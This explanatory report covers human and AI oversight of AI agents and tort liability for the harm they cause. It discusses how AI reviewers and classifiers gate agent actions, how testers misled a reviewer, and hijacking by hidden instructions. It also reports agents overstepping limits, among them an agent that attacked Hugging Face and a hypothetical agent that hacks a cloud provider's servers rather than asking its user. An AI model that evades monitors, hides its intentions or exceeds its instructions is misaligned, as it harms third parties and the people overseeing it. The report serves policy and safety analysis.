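Suppose a small firm uses an agent to pay its suppliers. Its bookkeeper can approve each payment before the agent sends it, watch the payments as they go out, ready to pause the agent, or check the ledger on Friday and try to recover any mistaken payments.

Approval can stop a bad payment before any money leaves, but it takes her time for every good one. Monitoring interrupts her less, but it works only if she can react before a payment goes through. The Friday review is good for spotting patterns, such as an invoice the agent paid twice, but it comes too late for money the firm can't get back. Shavit and colleagues therefore recommend that actions a person reviews only afterwards be easier to reverse than those she approves in advance.

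The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes four levels of human involvement. At the strictest level, a person approves every action. At the second, the person approves significant steps, such as any payment, and can take over at any time. At the third, the agent asks for approval only at critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount. At the loosest, the agent never asks for approval, though someone may audit its work later. IMDA accepts that continuously overseeing everything agents do becomes impractical at scale.

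### What the supervisor needs

Any of these arrangements can be formally in place without anyone overseeing the agent. To actually oversee it, the bookkeeper needs information, competence, time and the power to stop it.

If a fraudster has sent the firm a fake notice changing a supplier's bank details, the approval screen should show the person approving the payment that the account number is new. The agent's full log would be less useful because she would have to search it for the one line that matters. IMDA recommends short approval requests that make the risk clear. In one of its case studies, CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent, explains complicated commands in plain language. Before it backs up a database, for instance, it tells the user that the original will stay unchanged.

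The bookkeeper also has to know that a new account number just before a large payment is a common sign of fraud. IMDA gives the example of people who have an agent write software but lack the expertise to judge the code.

Time is the easiest of the four to lose, because a company can add agents without adding supervisors. Shavit and colleagues point out that the more decisions a person must approve, the less she can think about each one. They ask whether minimum review times would keep approval from becoming a "rubber stamp".

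Stopping an agent safely takes planning. If a user halts an agent that has sent two of the five invitations to a meeting, two people will turn up to a meeting that may not happen. Shavit and colleagues suggest that the agent should prepare for this, for example by setting up a message that goes to the two guests if it shuts down. Stopping an agent should also stop any other agents it has started, and the agent should have no way to obstruct the shutdown. In an emergency, though, stopping a faulty agent may do more harm than letting it continue.

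### What Article 14 and Singapore's framework require

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and policing. An agent that screens job applicants would normally be classed as high-risk, but one that pays invoices or books flights usually would not.

Under Article 14, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively, with measures that suit the risk, the setting and the system's autonomy. According to the text reproduced by the law firms Mishcon de Reya and activeMind.legal, those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar means. For remote biometric identification, such as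 picking out a face in a crowd, at least two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The two articles cover most of what the bookkeeper needs, but neither mentions time, though a court could read it into "support".

Article 14 also deals with automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. But it requires only that overseers can stay aware of the tendency, which is much weaker than requiring evidence that they catch errors. The website HumanXAI (2026) cites an analysis of Article 14 by Melanie Fink, who finds that automation bias and limited human attention make oversight significantly less effective.

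These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to the law firm Steptoe, they now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring. The leasing industry's association, Leaseurope, gives 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk systems embedded in products.

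Singapore's framework is broader, since it addresses any organisation that deploys agents, but MDDI, the digital ministry, presents it as guidance in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. IMDA advises organisations to require approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, and for unusual ones, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users should be able to add limits. For the riskiest actions, a reviewer might have to give written reasons before approving or rejecting. If the agent can't reach a supervisor, the system should refuse the action by default.

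Version 1.5 of the framework, published in May 2026 after feedback from more than 60 companies, adds two signs that reviewers may have stopped paying attention. One is that they rarely reject or change anything, and the other is that they respond very quickly. Both signs are ambiguous. A bookkeeper who rejects one payment in a hundred may be careless, or her agent may rarely make mistakes. A better test is to insert requests that she should refuse and count how many she catches. Airport security does something similar by adding fake images of weapons to X-ray screens.

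### OpenAI's seven practices of 2023

Shavit and colleagues made human approval one of seven practices in their white paper for OpenAI.

1. **Check that the agent suits the task.** Deployers or users should test it in conditions close to real use, because small error rates add up. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, it will complete 100 steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time.
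2. **Limit its actions and require approval.** A person should authorise acts such as large, irreversible transfers. Some acts should be impossible, and an agent can time out until someone reauthorises it.
3. **Give it cautious defaults.** It should assume that users would rather not spend money, and ask when their wishes are unclear.
4. **Make its activity legible.** Users should be able to see a record of what it did, ideally with its reasoning.
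5. **Monitor it automatically.** A second AI system can check the first at a speed and cost that people can't match.
6. **Make it traceable.** In high-stakes dealings, an identifier should link the agent to an accountable person.
7. **Keep it interruptible.** The user should always be able to shut it down.

The white paper describes these practices as insufficient even for the risks of AI systems at the time, and none of them covers protecting an agent from hijackers. Shavit and colleagues recommended relying more on human approval while tests of agents remained immature. They thought AI monitoring was promising but called its ultimate value uncertain. Three years later, OpenAI and Anthropic both rely much more on AI monitoring and ask users for approval less often, largely because of how users treated the requests.

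### How people respond to approval requests

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its requests to take a particular action, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of those requests are probably for harmless commands. But users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before it starts work. The gap suggests that people think about plans but approve commands with little thought, although some may reject a plan simply because they want something else.

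Anthropic then ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. They were working on someone else's code, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose own files were at risk. Anthropic also published the result to support a product that replaces manual approval. Even if real users were three times as careful as the testers, they would still approve more than half of the dangerous commands.

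Psychologists had found similar behaviour long before AI agents. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, people monitored a simulated flight, some of them with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid did worse. They missed events that the aid failed to flag, and they followed its advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it.

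Many users avoid approval requests. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point switched off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its own staff let its coding agent, Codex, run any command beginning with "python" without approval.

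Experienced users interrupt Claude Code more often, which is a more encouraging sign. But The Decoder considers the increase modest, and not all interruptions are oversight. In Anthropic's February data, users made 32% of interruptions to correct the agent or supply missing technical context, and 17% because they found it slow, stuck or excessive.

The same data suggest that people are less involved in harder work. In agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because the model that classified the calls sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Anthropic's explanation for the difference is that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

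Agents can make up for some of this by stopping to ask. Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Asking helps only when the agent recognises a problem and acts on it. One of the agents that attacked Hugging Face noted the problem but went ahead.

### How many reviewers a thousand agents would need

Even if reviewers stayed attentive, a large company could not hire enough of them. Suppose it runs 1,000 agents that each request approval 200 times a day. At 30 seconds per request, reviewing all 200,000 would take about 1,667 hours, which would require about 208 people working eight-hour shifts without breaks.

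If only 2% of the actions need a person's approval, reviewing the remaining 4,000 requests takes about 33 hours, and about four people are enough. The company could spend two minutes on each request and still need only 17 people.

Oversight then depends on sorting the actions correctly, because nobody looks at the other 196,000 before they happen. Suppose 100 of the day's actions are dangerous and the sorting system sends 90 of them to the reviewers. The other ten go ahead however good the reviewers are. If the reviewers refuse only 13.6% of dangerous requests, as Anthropic's testers did, they will stop about 12 of the 90. Sorting is therefore much more useful if the reviewers use the time it saves to check each action more carefully, or if the system itself blocks the worst actions.

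### AI systems that approve other AI systems' actions

OpenAI introduced such a system for Codex in April 2026, described in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026). Codex runs in a sandbox, which limits the files it can change and blocks network access. When it needs to do something outside the sandbox, a separate AI agent considers the user's intentions, the security policy and the likely effects, then approves or refuses. If the request is refused, Codex must find a safer way or ask the user. According to OpenAI's documentation, this changes who reviews the requests but doesn't give Codex more permissions.

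In an illustrative sample of 10,000 Codex actions within OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Manual approval would have interrupted users for each of the other 720. The reviewing agent approved 713 of them and refused seven. After those refusals, Codex found a safer route in four cases and asked the user in three.

An AI reviewer that approves 99% of requests looks like a rubber stamp by IMDA's first warning sign, so OpenAI also tested it on artificial cases that it should refuse. It refused 90.3% of cases in which the agent was overeager, for example by deleting data nobody had asked it to delete, and 99.3% of cases involving the main kinds of hidden-instruction attack.

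Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives "approval fatigue" as a reason for building a similar system. In auto mode, a classifier (a model trained to sort inputs) blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. Inside Anthropic, it stopped an agent that was about to shut down processes across roughly 2,000 units of a computing cluster, along with training runs on hundreds of chips. On 14 August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps.

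In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The human testers refused only six of the dangerous commands it allowed. If both had checked every command, together they would have caught 89.6%, so under those conditions a human reviewer would have added almost nothing.

Evidence from real use is less clear. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user did not explicitly request, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

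Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, to try to hijack the agents with hidden instructions. None of the attacks succeeded against recent Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded with the checks off, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19% of the time without its AI reviewer and about 6% with it, though OpenAI has since updated the reviewer.

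Both companies warn against relying completely on these systems. Trębacz and colleagues found that testers could mislead the reviewing agent into approving commands. The agent also reviews only actions that cross the sandbox's boundary, and a model that hid its intentions could make a harmful request look innocent. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

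### What people should still decide

Many people would insist that a person approve every consequential action an AI agent takes. A mistaken payment may be impossible to reverse, and approval means that someone decided to make it and can explain why. Scalable Capital, for example, makes customers confirm each trade that an AI assistant proposes.

Anthropic's experiment is the most serious evidence against this position. If most people approve a clearly dangerous command, approval adds little safety, and it gives the company someone to blame, like the operators in Elish's "moral crumple zones". But the testers were handling a stream of routine commands. A bookkeeper who sees two requests a week, both for large payments, has more reason to read them. The 39% rejection rate for plans also suggests that people can judge larger decisions. The case for approval is therefore good as long as companies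 keep the requests rare.

That is a reason to make oversight proportionate to risk, an approach Article 14 and IMDA both adopt. In February, Anthropic argued that rules should focus on whether people can effectively monitor an agent and intervene, rather than require approval of every action. The company would benefit from such rules, but its argument fits the evidence.

Somebody has to judge the risk in advance, and can misjudge it. A system that sorts actions by type would not have flagged any step in the lunch order as dangerous, yet together the steps put a guest in hospital. The company that does the sorting also profits from fewer interruptions. Supporters can reply that it is often easier to tell whether an action can be undone than whether it is a mistake, and that an auditor can check a random sample of unreviewed actions. Some harms would still get through, as they do when a tired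 reviewer checks every action.

OpenAI and Anthropic have gone furthest in letting AI monitor AI. The main danger is that the agent and its monitor fail together. Shavit and colleagues warned in 2023 that a malicious text could hijack the agent and then hijack the monitor when it read the same text. In reply, Trębacz and colleagues argue for keeping the two roles separate, because an agent trained to finish a task may treat an approval requirement as an obstacle, while the monitor only has to decide whether one action is safe.

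Companies can also set limits that no AI reviewer can waive. Anthropic's classifier, for example, is never supposed to approve sending a user's secrets to an outside system. AI monitoring can sensibly replace hundreds of routine approvals, but it is much less convincing as the only protection against a capable model trying to evade it.

Some tasks may be unsuitable for agents however well people monitor them. Mitchell and colleagues, cited in Anthropic's February study, argued in 2025 that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents because the risk grows with autonomy. Shavit and colleagues suggest more narrowly that it may be prudent to keep agents from controlling weapons.

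Critics of such limits can point out that people also make terrible mistakes, and that a ban would do harm wherever an agent made fewer. This objection is strong if accuracy is the only reason to want a human decision, but Shavit and colleagues note that a person in the loop may also preserve human dignity or make clear who is liable. A job applicant may reasonably want a person to decide whether to reject her, even if software would be slightly more accurate. X0PA, a recruitment software company in IMDA's case studies, leaves shortlisting and final selection to people. Leaving these decisions to people achieves little if the recruiter accepts every ranking the software produces.

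### Burnham's call for human control

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that countries should agree, as a core principle, that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four guardrails he wants in an international agreement.

- AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in.
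- Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks.
- The public should be able to trust that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Britain will hold the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" on this basis. Burnham suggested that the independent experts might work inside the AI companies, according to the transcript that committee member Byrne (2026) published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

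Burnham was mainly concerned with AI that improves itself with little or no human involvement, rather than agents that pay invoices. His first guardrail is monitoring with the power to intervene, which would not require a person to approve every action. OpenAI had the power to stop its agents in July, but its monitoring did not lead staff to the Hugging Face attack until more than a week after it began. An agreement that did not specify how quickly developers must detect a problem would not address much of what went wrong in that case.

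The harder objection to requiring human control is that nobody knows how to guarantee it for much stronger systems. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body, advised Burnham that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee it, though it was highly uncertain about this. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the institute sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems. Taken literally, a rule that people must always keep control would forbid companies to build such systems until better methods exist. Burnham's four guardrails include no such ban. Incident reports and outside checks could begin sooner, since neither depends on solving the technical problem.

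## Liability: fault, strict and vicarious rules compared

Even a firm that supervises its AI agents well will miss some of their mistakes, and a mistake may harm someone who has never dealt with the firm. That person usually can't sue under a contract, because normally only the parties to a contract can enforce it. They must rely on tort law, which covers most civil wrongs outside contract. Tort rules differ in what the injured person must prove and whom they can sue, and therefore in how much of the harm firms pay for.

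### What a victim must prove, and against whom

IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper that draws on a working group of more than 20 members of Singapore's legal community, describes a hypothetical case. Alice tells her personal assistant agent, supplied by Company Y, to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. Her card details are in a document stored with a cloud provider, Z, whose service is down for maintenance. Alice has told the agent to ask her before any high-impact action, but it notes in its written reasoning that she is asleep and the class may fill up, and it hacks into Z's servers. The attack prolongs Z's outage and exposes other customers' documents, and some of those customers then lose money to identity thieves.

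Under negligence, each victim must prove a duty of care, a breach of it and a resulting loss of a foreseeable kind. The working group saw difficulties at every step. Company Y has no dealings with Z's other customers, so a court might hold that it owed them no duty. Whether a party was careless depends on what it controlled. The developer could have trained the model to follow instructions and refuse illegal acts, and Y could have tested whether the agent did both. Few people would think it reasonable to expect Alice to watch the agent all night. Only the type of harm has to be foreseeable, but hacking may still be hard to foresee from an agent booking a class. If every party took reasonable care, the victims recover nothing.

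Under strict liability, the victim must show that the agent caused her loss and that the law makes this defendant responsible for it, but not that the defendant was careless. Courts have mostly limited this rule to dangerous things and activities. In the English case *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), a mill owner had to pay when water from his reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. Some of the lawyers in Singapore thought an agent that exceeds its instructions resembled the escaping water, while others objected to treating agents as dangerous.

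Product liability is only partly strict. The victim must prove that a product was defective and that the defect injured her or damaged her property, and she can usually sue the manufacturer or the seller. If the product left the factory with a flaw, such as a crack in a bottle, it doesn't matter how careful the manufacturer was. To challenge the design, however, she must show that a reasonable alternative existed, and to challenge the warnings, she must show that they were inadequate. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes this as a drift towards negligence. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* dates the US change for design defects to guidance that the American Law Institute published in 1998.

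According to *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025), courts would probably treat most of an agent's mistakes as design defects, so the victim would again have to argue about what was reasonable. Product liability also generally excludes purely financial loss. A patient injured by a medical agent might be able to use it, but Z, which lost money through downtime, probably couldn't.

Vicarious liability makes one party pay for a wrong that another commits while acting for it. The usual case is an employer who pays for an employee's carelessness at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body that promotes English law, published a legal statement on AI harms drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. A lawyer who advised them summarises it in Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*. According to the summary, nobody can be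 vicariously liable for what an AI system itself does, because the system is not a legal person, but an employer can still be liable for an employee who uses AI wrongfully.

This gives companies an incentive to replace employees with agents, even when the agents cause just as much harm. If a clerk carelessly sends a stranger's money to the wrong account, her employer must pay. If the employer replaces her with an agent that makes the same mistake, no employee has done anything wrong, and the victim must prove that the employer itself was careless. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* uses agency law as a guide to a rule that could close this gap by making the organisations that design, deploy and supervise agents liable.

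English law already closes part of the gap, because some duties stay with the organisation no matter who does the work. A National Health Service trust, for example, can't escape its duty to a patient by blaming the developer of a faulty AI tool. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) notes that the final statement covers these duties more fully than the draft did.

| Rule | What the victim must prove | Usual defendant | Main difficulty with agents |
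|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | A duty of care, a lack of reasonable care, and a foreseeable loss that resulted | Anyone whose carelessness contributed | The companies hold the evidence, and all of them may have been careful |
| Strict liability | That the agent caused the loss | Whoever the law names | Existing rules mostly concern dangerous activities |
| Product liability | A defect that caused injury or property damage | The manufacturer or seller | Software may not count as a product, and most financial losses fall outside the rule |
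| Vicarious liability | A wrong by someone acting for the defendant, usually an employee | The employer | An agent is not a person who can commit a wrong |

### A worked example with 100,000 tasks

Suppose a firm's agents carry out 100,000 tasks a year, and one task in 2,000 goes wrong and costs an outsider $4,000. That makes 50 errors and $200,000 of expected harm a year. The firm could prevent 80% of that harm by running a check that costs $100,000.

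A common test of reasonable care, named after the American judge Learned Hand, is whether a precaution costs less than the harm it would prevent. The check costs $100,000 and prevents $160,000 of harm, so reasonable care requires it. Ten errors still get through, causing $40,000 of harm.

Under negligence, a firm that runs the check has met its duty of care, so the ten victims bear the $40,000. Under strict liability, the firm pays that amount. The firm has good reason to run the check under both rules. Under strict liability, the check cuts the firm's total cost from $200,000 to $140,000.

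The choice of rule does affect which tasks are worth running. The check costs $1 per task, and the errors it misses cause another 40 cents of harm per task. The next table compares tasks by how much they bring the firm before it pays for checks or harm, assuming that the total cost of checking is proportional to the number of tasks.

| Value of a task to the firm | Firm's gain under negligence | Firm's gain under strict liability | Gain after counting victims' losses |
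|---|---|---|---|
| $0.80 | −$0.20 | −$0.60 | −$0.60 |
| $1.20 | $0.20 | −$0.20 | −$0.20 |
| $2.00 | $1.00 | $0.60 | $0.60 |

Under negligence, the firm runs the $1.20 task and makes 20 cents, while outsiders lose 40 cents on average. Under strict liability, the firm drops the task or finds a safer way to do it. Economists call this an effect on the level of activity, and Herbosch cites it as a weakness of negligence. The effect matters more for agents than for human workers because a firm can have an agent do many more tasks at little extra cost.

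The result changes if outsiders also benefit. Suppose each $1.20 task gives other people 50 cents of value that the firm can't charge for. The task is now worth running because it produces $1.70 of value for $1.40 of cost, but strict liability still makes it unprofitable for the firm. Herbosch's examples are AI that speeds up drug research for future patients and self-driving cars that reduce accidents. He suggests that compulsory insurance or public subsidies could spread part of the cost, since cutting compensation would solve the firm's problem at the victims' expense.

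Strict liability can also make victims less careful. If a victim could have avoided the loss by reading a bank statement, it makes sense to reduce their damages. Many American states do this, and some bar a claim once the victim's share of the fault reaches a certain level. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors and AI harms, cites research by Best and Donohue on states where a victim who is 51% at fault gets nothing. Juries there were less likely to put the victim's fault above 50% than juries in states that only reduce the damages. The bar may therefore be less harsh in practice than it is on paper.

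### Proving that a missing check caused the loss

Now suppose the firm skips the check. This is careless, but each victim must still show that the check would have prevented her loss. Civil courts generally ask whether this is more likely than not. The check would have stopped 40 of the 50 errors, so each victim can point to an 80% chance that it would have prevented hers, and all 50 may win.

With a weaker check, the victims could all lose their cases. If the check costs $50,000 and prevents 40% of the harm, a saving of $80,000, reasonable care still requires it. But each victim can show only a 40% chance that it would have helped her. Unless the records contain more information about individual errors, the firm pays nothing even though it was careless.

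Courts have met this problem in medicine, where a late diagnosis may reduce a patient's chance of recovery from 40% to nothing. Some compensate the patient for the lost chance itself. If the firm in the example were held liable this way, each victim would receive 40% of $4,000, or $1,600. The firm would pay $80,000 in all, exactly the harm its carelessness caused. Herbosch wants courts to use this approach for AI outside medicine too. Whittaker reports a related approach in English courts, which may ask whether a defendant "materially contributed" to the damage, even if nobody can prove that the damage would not have happened otherwise.

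### Garcia v. Character Technologies

If software isn't a product, victims can't use product liability against its developer. The question came up in a lawsuit over the death of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who took his own life in 2024 after long conversations with chatbots on the Character.AI app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which made the app, and Google, which had supplied technology and computing power. The companies argued that product liability could not apply because the app was a service.

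In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court for the Middle District of Florida, let most of the case proceed. She held that the app was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in its design and not from the ideas it expressed, since courts don't usually treat ideas, words or images as products. Garcia complained that the app did not confirm users' ages, had no way to report problems, did not let users exclude indecent content, and had characters that imitated human mannerisms. Conway relied partly on an earlier Florida ruling that the Lyft app was a product, in a case where a Lyft driver had hit someone.

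The judge also allowed the claim that Google was liable as a component maker to proceed. Suppliers are not normally liable for a finished product merely because it contains their part. But Garcia had alleged that Google was substantially involved in integrating its models into the app and provided services tailored to the company's needs. A developer that sells the same model access to every customer would have a better defence.

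Conway was ruling on whether the claims could go ahead, so she assumed Garcia's allegations were true, and nobody tested them at trial. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle this and other cases. Fortune (2026) reported that the court filings contained no details of the terms and no admission of liability. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case. Axios' *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026) says these would be the first resolutions in a wave of similar suits.

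The ruling is still useful to later plaintiffs. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) describes it as part of a trend in which American courts look at what software does and how its makers designed it. That should help victims of AI agents, because an agent that deletes a database or sends a payment does more than express an idea. However, their losses are often purely financial, so many would have no claim even if courts clearly ruled that agents are products.

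Whittaker explains that Britain's Consumer Protection Act of 1987 covers AI in physical goods such as robots but probably not software alone. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, intends to review the Act. The European Union already has a new Product Liability Directive, which covers AI systems sold after 9 December 2026.

### The case for strict liability for developers

Supporters of strict liability for developers argue mainly that developers are best placed to prevent harm, can insure against it, and hold the evidence. A victim would also no longer have to work out which of several companies was at fault. *Acting with AI* (2026) generally prefers to examine how a person and an agent divided the planning, but accepts that strict liability serves victims better when evidence of this is unavailable.

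The claim about prevention is convincing when a developer runs its own model, because the developer can retrain the model, monitor its use and withdraw it. If better training halved the error rate, every firm using the model would benefit at once, and the training may cost much less than separate checks at each firm.

With an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, the developer loses most of this control at release. It can't recall the copies or see how people use them, and users can remove the safeguards. Strict liability would make the developer consider later harm when it chooses whether to release the model. But the developer would also have to pay for harm caused by versions that strangers had altered, and it might stop releasing weights altogether. That would protect some potential victims but hurt researchers and small firms that rely on open models.

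Misuse by deployers raises a similar problem. Suppose a developer sells a model for drafting emails, and a deployer lets it send payments without any check. If only the developer is liable, the deployer saves the $100,000 that the check cost in the earlier example and pays for none of the extra harm. IMDA's working group worried about this kind of moral hazard. The developer could try to recover the damages from the deployer afterwards, but it would bear the risk that the deployer is bankrupt.

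Some members of the group also objected that strict liability treats a company that invested in safety exactly like one that didn't. The worked example suggests otherwise, because the firm that runs the check pays for ten errors and the firm that skips it pays for 50. Strict liability ignores how much care a company took, but a company that causes less harm pays less.

A developer that charges for each use can insure itself more easily, because it can add 40 cents to the price of a task and use the money to pay claims or a premium. An open-weight developer may earn nothing from each use, which leaves it no price to raise. An insurer would also struggle to estimate how often people use the model and for what.

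Liability is a weak deterrent to very large harms, even when developers charge for their products. Suppose a start-up with $1 million in assets takes a one-in-1,000 risk of causing $1 billion in damage. The expected harm is $1 million. But the start-up can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only $1,000, and it has little financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. Strict liability doesn't change this calculation, and a negligence rule may not either. Compulsory insurance could, if insurers priced the risk correctly and offered enough cover. A cap on damages would make that cover easier to find, but victims would bear any losses above the cap.

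Large developers have far more money, but thousands of firms may use the same model. A single fault in it could make all those firms' agents fail in the same week. Insurers prefer risks that rarely produce claims all at once, such as house fires in different cities.

A developer usually holds only part of the evidence. In the case of the lunch order that put a guest in hospital, the crucial messages passed between other companies' agents. An open-weight developer may have no record of the harmful task at all. This is a better argument for requiring whoever holds the records to disprove fault than for making developers pay in every case. Herbosch points out that shifting the burden of proof this way would also encourage companies to keep good logs.

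Strict liability therefore makes most sense for a developer that runs and sells a model, when the model fails in a use the developer intended or invited. It makes much less sense for open-weight models that others have modified.

### Herbosch's case for refining tort law

Herbosch thinks legal scholars exaggerate how much AI disrupts the law. He argues that an agent's unpredictable output doesn't defeat a negligence claim, because the general category of harm is usually foreseeable for current systems. Nor does he see doubts about causation as unique to AI, since they also arise whenever a sick patient gets worse after poor treatment. He concludes that tort law should be refined rather than replaced.

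His refinements would make developers strictly liable for the harm their agents cause, unless a deployer made an informed and voluntary choice to take the risk or the agent produces large benefits for outsiders. Deployers would remain liable only for negligence, but the more they knew, the higher the standard they would have to meet. A doctor who uses a simple classification tool and has read a clear account of its limits would face something close to strict liability if she relied on it wrongly. The owner of a self-driving car, who can't understand all the ways it might fail, would face a lower standard.

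This gives developers a reason to tell deployers about faults, because disclosure moves part of the liability to the deployers. It could also encourage long lists of vague warnings. IMDA's group raised that concern about general-purpose agents, because it is hard to give a more specific warning than that they may act unpredictably. In the test case, Company Y had told Alice that the agent "may sometimes take unexpected actions" and that she was responsible for them. That warning would not have helped her foresee the attack on Z, so a court that followed Herbosch should give it little weight.

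Herbosch also proposes that courts treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, so that liability would not depend on the developer's care. This fits well when, for example, a contractor mislabels a thousand medical scans, because the finished model departs from what its developer intended, like a cracked bottle. It fits badly when the developer got exactly the data it wanted and the data turned out to be too narrow. IMDA's group noted that there is no definitive number of examples needed to train a model properly, so the parties would soon be arguing about what was reasonable.

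His confidence about foreseeability may also soon be out of date, because he wrote in 2025 about systems that perform specific, targeted tasks. Some of the lawyers in Singapore expect more general agents to cause types of harm that nobody could have foreseen, which might leave no one liable in negligence. Others replied that everyone knows agents behave unexpectedly, so companies that release them accept that risk. The second view is attractive, but it comes close to strict liability, because a company could never argue that a harm was unforeseeable.

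Other influential groups share Herbosch's preference for existing law. Lavy and colleagues conclude that English common law can deal with AI harms, and the American Law Institute is drafting principles of AI liability based on established tort doctrine. Neither group goes as far as Herbosch on strict liability. Critics think existing law still places too little liability on developers. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds essential gaps in liability, especially for model developers.

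### Whether deployers or developers should pay

The main argument against putting liability on developers is that deployers decide what an agent does, which accounts it can reach and who checks its work. The same error rate may be harmless in an agent that suggests film titles and disastrous in one that adjusts doses of medicine. Lavy and colleagues broadly agree. They think a careless user is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, as is the developer of an application for a narrow purpose. But they think the developer of a general-purpose model is in most circumstances unlikely to be liable for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses.

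There are exceptions. The law firm A&O Shearman points out that under the English statement a developer might be liable if it created a "source of danger", and that an application developer might take on a duty of care by supplying software updates.

Kolt identifies a side effect of this approach. If developers face a higher standard for specialised agents than for general ones, well-resourced companies such as OpenAI and Google may avoid building specialised agents. A hospital, for example, would then have to adapt a general agent itself, even though the developer might have done so more safely.

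Deployers also control less than the argument assumes. They can't inspect a closed model's training, and most developers of agents publish no results from internal safety tests. Deployers may also have little bargaining power, and Clifford Chance (2026) warns that many technology contracts leave the business customer with the risk of an agent's actions. Such a contract doesn't stop an injured outsider from suing the developer. But if it also requires the customer to reimburse the developer, the customer may end up paying even under a strict liability rule that applies only to developers.

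Research ICT Africa, a think tank in Cape Town, considers liability from the victim's position. *Who is responsible for agentic AI?* (Rens and Haller, 2025) recommends changes that would let victims hold service providers liable, because these companies are often best able to pay compensation. The think tank's *Determining responsibility for agentic AI* instead emphasises developers, who it says should be responsible for technology they profit from. It objects that current rules leave users to bear the social costs.

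The argument about ability to pay is strongest when the developer is far away. A victim in Cape Town may find it much easier to sue the company that sells an agent there than a developer in California. Ability to pay is a weaker argument when the aim is safety, since a rich company isn't necessarily the one that could have prevented the harm. The argument from profit is about fairness, and it also applies to deployers, since they make money from agents too.

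Rens and Haller want agents to carry trace codes that would reveal when many failures have a common cause, which would help insurers as well as victims. They also want people to be able to interrupt any agent, and developers to disclose source code so that others can find the causes of faults. Disclosing source code would help less than it seems, because a language model's behaviour comes mostly from its training and not from code that an expert could read. Test results and logs would usually be more informative. They also cite the "Flash Crash", the sudden fall in American share prices in 2010, as a harm for which liability was hard to determine. This example is weak because the crash involved much simpler automated trading programs and most prices recovered within the hour.

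A law can also let a victim sue both developer and deployer and leave the court to divide the loss. Colorado took this approach in 2026 for discrimination claims over important decisions that automated systems materially influenced. According to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, developers and deployers there share liability based on their relative fault. IMDA's group discussed a version in which one company compensates the victim first and then claims contributions from the others, so that victims are paid sooner. The group worried that legislators would have to choose that company in advance, and that the later disputes would still depend on complex technical evidence. But the companies would have those disputes among themselves, after the victim had been paid.

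### What insurers did in 2025 and 2026

All these proposals depend on somebody being able to pay, and companies usually rely on insurance for that. Until recently, many had what insurers call silent cover, meaning that a general policy that didn't mention AI might pay for an injury an AI system caused.

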